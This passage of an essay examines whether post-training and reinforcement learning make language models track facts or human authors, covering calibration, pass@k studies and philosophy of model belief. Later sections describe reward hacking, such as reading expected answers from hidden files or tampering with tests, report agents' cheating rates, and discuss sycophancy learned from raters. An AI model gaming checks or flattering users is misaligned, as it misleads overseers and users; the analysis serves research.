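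In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, so post-training isn't the only cause.

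Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration follows from the training loss. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, but that answer is correct only 60% of the time. The model's average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question how likely it is to give each answer.

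An answer is "right" here if it matches the text, so a perfectly calibrated predictor will still give a common myth a high probability. Good calibration on a quiz shows that the model can predict the answer key, which is accurate only because its writers checked the facts.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the chat format was to blame. They compared six pairs of base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. These are the averages, where a calibration error of 0 is perfect:

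| Model and format | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Assistant training causes most of the damage. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive than the base version to how a question was worded.

A network can become less well calibrated without losing information. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, the alternative has a 40% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives each answer at those rates earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.60. Training therefore favors putting 100% probability on the likelier answer, so the output probability no longer shows how likely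 that answer is to be right, even if the network's estimate is still 60%.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes correcting this with a penalty equal to the gap between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But this penalty would still favor overconfidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.48 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.40 when it states 100%. Squaring the gap would make 60% the best choice.

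### The rater as another target

Preference training also encourages the model to represent the people who judge its answers. Suppose 40% of raters wrongly believe a drug works, and every rater prefers an answer that matches their own belief. A model that always tells the truth wins 60% of comparisons. If users reveal their opinion in the question and the rater shares it, a model that agrees with the user wins every time. Such a model resembles the human simulator in the diamond example, which reports what a person would conclude.

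*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Raters may also prefer answers that sound confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

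Nakkiran and colleagues measured one effect of preference training by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated. We would expect this if the model had learned that raters like confidence, but we would also expect it from any training that rewards choices instead of forecasts, so the result doesn't show that the network represents a rater.

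### Why a more truthful assistant fits both stories

Post-training might make a model's answers more accurate by selecting a truthful character, or by training the model to report the facts themselves. In the drug example, selecting the careful authors raised accuracy from 81.5% to 95% without changing what the model had recorded about any drug. Rewarding correct verdicts could produce the same improvement by making the output depend more directly on that record. Both explanations are consistent with higher test scores and with truth directions that survive post-training.

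The explanations lead to different predictions when even a careful author would be wrong, or when someone other than the Assistant is speaking. The predictions below are inferred from the arguments, and also cover the possibility that the model learned mainly to please raters.

| Measurement | A truthful character was selected | The facts became the target | Approval became the target |
|---|---|---|---|
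| Mistakes that careful writers share, although the training text contains evidence against them | They remain | They become rarer | They remain if raters share them |
| The base model, prompted to write as a careful expert | It is about as accurate as the assistant | It is less accurate | It is about as accurate but less pleasing |
| The same answer from the Assistant or the user | Confidence depends on the speaker | Confidence stays the same | Confidence depends on what raters like |
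| A document by a mistaken writer, outside any chat | The model continues the mistake | The model tends to correct it | The model continues the mistake |
| A user who states a false opinion | The Assistant disagrees | The Assistant disagrees | The Assistant tends to agree |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They presented every possible answer to a question, right or wrong, as either the model's own response or the user's suggestion. Models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The speaker's identity was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, so confidence based only on the facts would have been the same for both speakers. In normal conversations, though, the Assistant's answers are probably more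 reliable than a user's guesses, and the models may have learned to rely on that.

The coin-flip experiment is evidence that post-training changes more than the Assistant's character, but it tested preferences rather than facts. To test facts, researchers could have a base model and its post-trained version continue an article by someone who believes a medical myth. If only the post-trained version corrected the myth, post-training would have changed how the model predicts other writers as well as how it portrays the Assistant.

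## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks shifts models toward the world

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people like, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching the solution to a mathematics problem or passing software tests. Because the score depends on whether an answer is right, RLVR might shift a model's answers away from what people would write and toward what is true.

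### How RLVR works

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, usually with its reasoning first. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like those that passed more probable and answers like those that failed less probable.

A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

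A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR therefore has no signal on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning.

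A familiar puzzle shows how RLVR differs from prediction. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If 60% of the texts containing this puzzle answered "10 cents", an ideal predictor would give that answer a 60% probability. Under RLVR, "10 cents" scores 0 no matter how many people write it.

RLVR still depends partly on human text. It usually starts from a model that learned from text, and it can reinforce only answers that the model already writes at least occasionally.

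### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act. They distinguish human prejudgment, which is an expert's opinion of an answer, from grounded rewards, which measure the answer's effects. An expert who reads a cake recipe gives a prejudgment, while a person who reports how the cake tasted gives a grounded reward. In the painkiller example, a doctor's opinion of the model's advice is a prejudgment, and a measurement of whether patients felt less pain is a grounded reward.

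According to Silver and Sutton, prejudgment limits a system's performance because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. They suggest that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by making predictions and running experiments. In the earlier example where every careful author copied one newsletter, a system that could test the drug would have a reason not to repeat the newsletter's mistakes.

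Their main example is AlphaProof, which scored at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Sutton went further in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that a system would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said they imitate people, who do have a model of the world. He also argued that pretraining has no goal, so there is no right thing to say and therefore nothing for the model's supposed knowledge to be about.

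Patel objected that next-token prediction also involves making a prediction and then correcting it. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. Patel also suggested that learning from experience could start from imitation, because a model trained to imitate can get some answers right, and further training can reinforce those.

Sutton's position is too strong as a claim about what networks represent. The Othello and chess models inferred the board from moves alone, and researchers changed the models' moves by editing that inferred board. Ordinary text also records many outcomes that its writers couldn't have predicted, such as the results of experiments. Sutton's position is stronger on the consequences of a model's own actions, which nobody had recorded when pretraining took place. In a more recent interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton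 and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton said that mathematics is more like planning, because it means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. On that view, much of today's RLVR wouldn't shift a model toward the world, because a model can become much better at proofs without learning anything about painkillers.

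### Distinctions that text supports weakly

Dalla Riva offers a formal reason to expect some shift. A model under pressure to be simple may lose weak distinctions, and Dalla Riva suggests that these include mathematical validity and the correctness of code, since a proof with one false step looks much like a valid proof.

A second source of tasks can rescue such a distinction. If it supplies a share α of all tasks, the separation between two states is

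s(α) = (1 − α) · s₀ + α · s₁,

where s₀ is how far apart their forecasts are in ordinary text and s₁ is how far apart they are in the new tasks. If the model only keeps distinctions above a threshold ε, and s₀ is below the threshold while s₁ is above it, the new tasks rescue the distinction when

α > (ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

Suppose the separation between valid and flawed proofs is 0.01 in text and 0.41 in tasks with a proof checker, and the threshold is 0.05. The new tasks then have to make up more than 10% of the total.

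The same formula suggests how a model could lose distinctions between authors. If two kinds of author are 0.06 apart in text and the checkable tasks don't distinguish them at all, their separation falls below the threshold once those tasks exceed a sixth of the total. Dalla Riva proves that added tasks never reduce a separation to zero as long as some text prediction remains, but the remaining separation may be too weak for the model to keep the distinction. However, the formula describes what training rewards, not what the weights retain, and the comparisons of base models and chatbots showed that representations often remain after the training that produced them has ended.

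Dalla Riva tested the idea with small transformers and code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. One test varied the share of training examples that carried a label showing whether their brackets balanced. The loss on these labels fell from 25.6 when no examples had them to 0.19 when all did.

A second test, which used no labels, varied the share of training code that kept its brackets and measured how much better the model predicted real code than code with shuffled brackets. The score was −0.002 with no bracketed code, 0.46 with 10% and 0.78 with 100%. These results support the idea that a modest amount of the right data can restore a distinction. But both tests used only next-token prediction, so they aren't evidence about the effect of rewards. Dalla Riva's second source also includes user preferences, which don't necessarily favor the facts.

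### New abilities or better selection

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, its effect resembles choosing a more competent author. Researchers have tried to test this by giving models many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model with a 1% chance per attempt will solve it within 128 attempts about 72% of the time.

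Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 attempts fell.

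Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time will almost certainly solve both within 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero, the average rises from 5% to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

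Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. They conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Here imitating a stronger model added more than reinforcement learning did, which is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton's argument would lead us to expect.

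Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They counted a solution only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

They also explain how checking only final answers could improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. The average score is then 0.42, so correct reasoning has an average advantage of about 0.97 standard deviations and flawed reasoning about −0.24. Training therefore favors correct reasoning, as long as it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning.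 Even so, after 180 training steps, Wen and colleagues' model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of its correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

The two studies disagree about how often base models reach right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, which is harder, they found valid solutions for five of six. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but their judge was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RLVR, so it may have been better at following reasoning in that style. Their trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, probably because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes physics and more varied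 answers. This result matches the corpus account's prediction that gains would stay close to the format of the training tasks.

### Building new procedures from old steps

Longer training may produce different results. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe ProRL, a 2025 study in which a model solved some problems after prolonged training that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. With an ordinary base model, it is hard to know whether the solutions were absent or only very rare, so Abdulsalam and colleagues set up a case where they knew all the pretraining data.

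In one experiment, researchers pretrained a transformer on a made-up grammar in which, for example, the string "dff" can be replaced by "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, a solution that used only these basic replacements would exceed that limit. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved only 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

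It did so by combining basic steps into shortcuts. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and overtook the basic steps after about 12,500.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with an imitation method that used the same checker but trained the model to predict its own successful solutions. Imitation improved the model faster at first and then stalled, because the model copied everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures. If an invalid step appears in 2 of 4 successes and 10 of 12 failures, imitation copies it about half the time, while GRPO makes it less likely. So training a model to predict only its correct solutions isn't equivalent to learning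 from a reward, as GRPO does.

Results for agents that search for information support a similar conclusion, but less clearly. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, either by having it imitate expert searches or by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

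| Kind of question | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind, the model could solve five questions only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The comparison with imitation is stronger, since the model could solve nine questions only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already had, and that the training improved how the model used the information it found more than what the model searched for.

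*KARL* (2026) reports a larger difference for another search agent, whose best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have succeeded. The starting point also matters. When *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining, success on school mathematics problems rose with one attempt and with 32. Where the original model could already solve more problems, the absolute gains also tended to be larger, or at least the final scores were higher.

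The results are compatible if RLVR can combine steps that a model already has but can't easily supply missing ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites related evidence that changing the pretraining data changes which behaviors reinforcement learning later amplifies. The grammar experiment doesn't fit the view that reinforcement learning only selects among behaviors learned in pretraining, because no author in the data had used the shortcuts. But every shortcut follows from rules in the data, so the model gained a better procedure without gaining a new fact.

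Most of this evidence comes from models' outputs, and fewer studies compare what happens inside the network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes new attention heads that emerge in reasoning models during post-training. It also cites evidence that RLVR works more by activating or rearranging existing abilities than by adding knowledge. The new heads could reflect better reasoning, a better record of the facts, or both. A more direct test would apply the same truth probes before and after RLVR, on subjects the training tasks didn't cover.

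### Training on what happened

A language model can also learn to predict text that no person wrote. Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes a Code World Model with 32 billion parameters. Some of the model's training data shows the values of a Python program's variables after each line runs. Other data shows what an agent typed into a computer and how the computer responded. The model learns to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's responses.

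Training a model to predict a computer's responses is still next-token prediction, but the tokens come from a different source. A Python interpreter's output, like the weather station's automatic log, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the program should do. So the choice between prediction and reward may matter less than what determines the right answer. Tracking the computer's state helps a model predict its responses, even if the model is never rewarded for completing a task.

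Models can also be trained to predict events outside a computer. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast the answers to prediction-market questions and rewarded it according to what happened. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated. This fits Silver and Sutton's argument better than mathematics does, because the result of an election can't be deduced from definitions. But a model can forecast well by learning how much to trust different news sources and how often similar events occur, so better forecasts may reflect a better model of authors, a better model of events, or both.

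### Mathematics that no author had written

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that no one had written down before. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

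In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean community, certified it as correct.

These results show that a model can do more than repeat or rearrange what some author already believed. The first two are especially clear evidence because they contradict conjectures in the models' training data. Someone who had only surveyed mathematicians' opinions might have guessed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but couldn't have written the proof.

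These results don't rule out the more careful forms of the authors account. A network might portray a mathematician who is better than any real one, much as some chess models outplayed everyone in their training data. Mathematical conclusions also follow from definitions and theorems already in the text, so the model needs more skill than the writers had but no observations they lacked, as with Yudkowsky's list of prime numbers. It couldn't use the same method to find out whether an untested drug relieves pain.

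The results also don't show which stage of training was responsible. The systems had been through pretraining and post-training, and may then have searched for a long time with help from people and proof checkers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude moved ahead near the end.

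A checker makes even very rare successes useful. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, it would have about a 63% chance of writing at least one valid proof over a million attempts, and the checker would find it. To isolate RLVR's contribution, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, guidance and number of attempts as the trained model. Even then, the comparison would measure ability, not what the network represents.

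### The checker as a target

A checker comes between the facts and the reward, much as an author comes between the facts and the page. Preference training has the same problem with human raters. How closely the score follows the facts depends on the check:

| Training signal | What determines the score | How the score can depart from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | The next token in the document | The author is wrong or dishonest |
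| Mathematics with an answer key | Whether the final answer matches | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning reaches the right answer |
| Software tests | Whether the program passes | The tests miss a fault, or the model tampers with them |
| A proof checker | Whether every step is valid | The formal statement isn't the one people meant |
| Forecasts of events | What happened | The question is badly worded, or the forecast was lucky |

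Wen and colleagues' explanation of why RLVR improves reasoning also explains why it can encourage cheating. Suppose honest work passes a test 60% of the time, and finding the expected answers in a hidden file passes 90% of the time. Because the checker gives both kinds of success the same score, training favors the method that passes more often, and honest work becomes less likely.

Cheating on tasks is common in some current models. The security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models went through many kinds of training, so the figures don't show how much of the cheating RLVR caused. But the wide range suggests that developers can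 train on checkable tasks without producing a model that cheats half the time.

The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the scope of the task. It didn't prompt any models to cheat, and it treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took prohibited actions after writing text that raised concerns about them. NIST, the US standards agency, also found agents that solved evaluation tasks with information they weren't supposed to have.

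The models in these cases still represent the world. An agent needs accurate information about the files, the test and often the rules to find a hidden answer. A checker is also part of the world, and RLVR rewards a model for tracking whatever parts of the world affect its score. Those may include the facts a question is about, the way the checker works, or both.

Mistakes in an answer key would help show whether a model has learned the facts or the key. Suppose a key is wrong at random for 5% of problems. A model can't predict which ones, so the best it can do is give correct answers and pass 95% of the time. If the errors instead follow a rule, such as always rounding down, a model that learns the rule can pass every time. Training then rewards matching the key even where it is wrong. Similarly, Krestnikov's models had more trouble rejecting consistent errors in text than random ones.

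Researchers could train a base model on such a key and probe its activations before and after. If a probe could still recover the correct answer when the model wrote the key's wrong one, the model would have kept the facts and also learned a rule for satisfying the checker. If a truth probe that had worked on these problems before training now classified the key's wrong answers as true, training would have changed the signal that the probe detects.

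## Who holds the belief: the network, the character or nobody

A model trained on a faulty answer key might write the key's wrong answer while its activations still contain the correct one. Anyone who says the model "believes" one of these answers has to decide what "the model" refers to.

If the network models the world, it may keep one record of the facts and use it no matter who seems to be speaking. "The model believes that p" could then mean that p is part of this record. If the network models authors, it represents many people's views and may have none of its own. "The model believes that p" is then incomplete until we name a speaker, just as "the play believes that p" would be if the play's characters disagreed. If the network models only the corpus, the sentence is shorthand for a claim about what people have written.

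A network could record the facts accurately and still have no beliefs, because on most theories a belief also has to help guide action.

### Three probabilities

People often treat the probability a model gives to a sentence as its confidence that the sentence is true. An advertisement shows why that can go badly wrong. Suppose an ideal predictor has read trial reports that give a new painkiller a 30% chance of working. It is now predicting an advertisement by a copywriter who has seen only the company's own material. Such a copywriter believes in the drug 90% of the time if it works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that this copywriter believes in it is therefore

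0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

Copywriters call a drug effective 95% of the time if they believe in it and 90% of the time if they don't, so the chance that the advertisement calls it effective is

0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.90 = 0.93.

The predictor assigns a 93% chance that the claim will be written, a 62% chance that the speaker believes it and a 30% chance that it is true. These numbers are consistent because they are the probabilities of different events.

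The probability of a particular word is different again. If half the copywriters who praised the drug wrote "powerful" instead, "effective" would get only about 47%, although nobody's opinion had changed. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes Keeling and Street's argument that this gap between tokens and propositions is an intractable "bridging problem". Keeling and Street also distrust the alternatives to token probabilities, because a model's stated confidence is itself randomly generated text and agreement among repeated answers depends on settings such as temperature.

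Grouping answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, accounts for the difference in wording but not for the speaker, because 50 samples from the copywriter would still measure the 93%.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but don't believe any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. They defend it against one objection and then raise another.

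On this view, a model's words have meaning only because people's words do. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word still refers to him in a photocopy, even one made by accident, because a chain of causes connects the copy to the biographer. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's meaning derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning.

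An obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald begin their answer with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human writing. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be an accident, like one shaped by wind in the sand. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original's structure.

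Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. The words in a new sentence inherit their meanings from human use, and the whole sentence inherits its intelligibility from the training text, so new text can have derivative meaning. Preserving grammar alone isn't enough for this in general, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense.

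Intelligible sentences can be false, so this defense doesn't require the model to record any facts, though it allows for that. A network might need to record facts to write sensibly about drugs, and a defender of bibliotechnism could accept this while denying that the network believes anything.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem than new sentences. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

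In Lederman and Mahowald's stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. Neither the picture nor this use of the names existed before. They assumed that models could do this and left systematic tests to others. Coding agents now do something similar when they name a new function and call it from another file.

A defender of bibliotechnism might look for a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

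- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough for their words to count as meaningful.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
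- **The user.** If a random program happened to produce the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply. However, a reader can understand a sentence made by the wind just as easily as one made by a person, so the reply needs some other way to explain why only the person's sentence has meaning.

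A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Whether that is literally true depends on what an intention is. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behavior well by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation is simple and makes accurate predictions in many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and predicts more. But saying that someone bought coffee because they wanted it is far simpler than explaining the purchase in terms of their cells, and almost as accurate.

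By this standard, the Starlight case is evidence of an intention, because assuming an intention helps us predict how the model will answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, only that it is reasonable to give it some credence. Suppose someone gives it 40% credence, and new names raise their estimate that models have beliefs if interpretationism is true from 50% to 90%. If their estimate under every other theory stays at 10%, their overall estimate rises from 26% to 42%.

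As a further check, researchers could keep the name "Marion Starlight" and regenerate everything after it, as in the game of 20 questions. If the new descriptions fitted different people, the model probably wasn't representing any particular person when it wrote the name. The picture example avoids this problem because the picture is already in the text when the model names its parts.

### Replies from those who say nobody believes anything

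Some philosophers accept that the new names refer but look for a less demanding explanation. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests that a model might be able to have a particular thing in mind without full beliefs or intentions about it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because words need certain intentions behind them to have it and models can't plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reply to this kind of view that a text's apparent meaning is at least some evidence that it has meaning. They also think derivative meaning explains most of a model's text without assuming that the model has a mind, which leaves less reason to call all of it meaningless.

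Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the obstacle is social. To assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge and hold you to, and in a conversation with a chatbot, only the human can take one on. Fenoglio says no behavioral evidence could show otherwise, because assertion requires a position within a social practice, not an ability that a test could measure. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

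This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what a chatbot tells a patient, but it has little bearing on what the network records internally. A network could track which drugs work and use that information without having any standing in a human practice.

Other philosophers start from ordinary speech. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to chatbots is some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could outweigh it. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that we correctly say chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people also talk about what Hamlet believes, so we can't tell from everyday speech whether a chatbot's belief belongs to the network or to a character.

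### A different believer in each conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute with new terms. He says that the entity we talk to when we use a language model has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret it, from its behavior, as believing p. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers doesn't claim that it is one. He calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

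Chalmers then asks what has these quasi-beliefs. Congdon goes through the candidates:

| Candidate | Chalmers's reason for accepting or rejecting it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Rejected, because they are only numbers until a computer runs them |
| One piece of hardware | Rejected, because it serves many users, and a conversation can move to other hardware |
| A running copy of one model, spread over several machines | Rejected, because the company can switch models partway through without apparently ending the conversational partner |
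| The thread, a series of running copies that each receive the conversation so far | Accepted, because the conversation connects each step to the last |

If Chalmers is right, two users of the same chatbot could be talking to partners with opposite quasi-beliefs. That fits the authors account well, since on his view the believer exists only within one conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that characters are only projections in the user's mind because they are spread over many machines. He notes that several models may contribute to one conversation, so there is no single mind for the character to be. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Chalmers, as *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* retells it, compares a thing spread out in this way to an online shopping cart. No single computer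 contains the cart, but a customer can still put things in it and find them there later. The comparison shows that a virtual thing can be real and last over time, but not that it can believe anything.

Congdon thinks a model's quasi-beliefs are better described as predictions about a context than as a psychological state, because they reverse as soon as a user tells the model to play a villain. Some role-play results support a partial reply. The model trained on Darwin's answers usually gave up his outdated beliefs when challenged, and its truth signal hardly moved. If we interpret all of its behavior and not only its first answer, we might conclude that it was pretending. This reply works less well for the more heavily trained characters, which often defended their false beliefs.

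### Whether unstable behavior rules out beliefs

The same problem leads Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) to leave open the question in their title, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They divide it into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable tendencies to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. The main philosophical theories of representation require internal states to carry information about the world, affect behavior, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from a selection process. They argue that models meet each condition, often citing the Othello experiments or similar work.

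It is less clear whether models act on beliefs and desires. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes and tests code, and changes its plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say that it believes a file contains a bug and wants to fix it. But the goal comes from the user's prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that current agents start each session without memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also greatly change a model's behavior, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

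They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or a single agent might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people. In that case, unstable answers would be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs.

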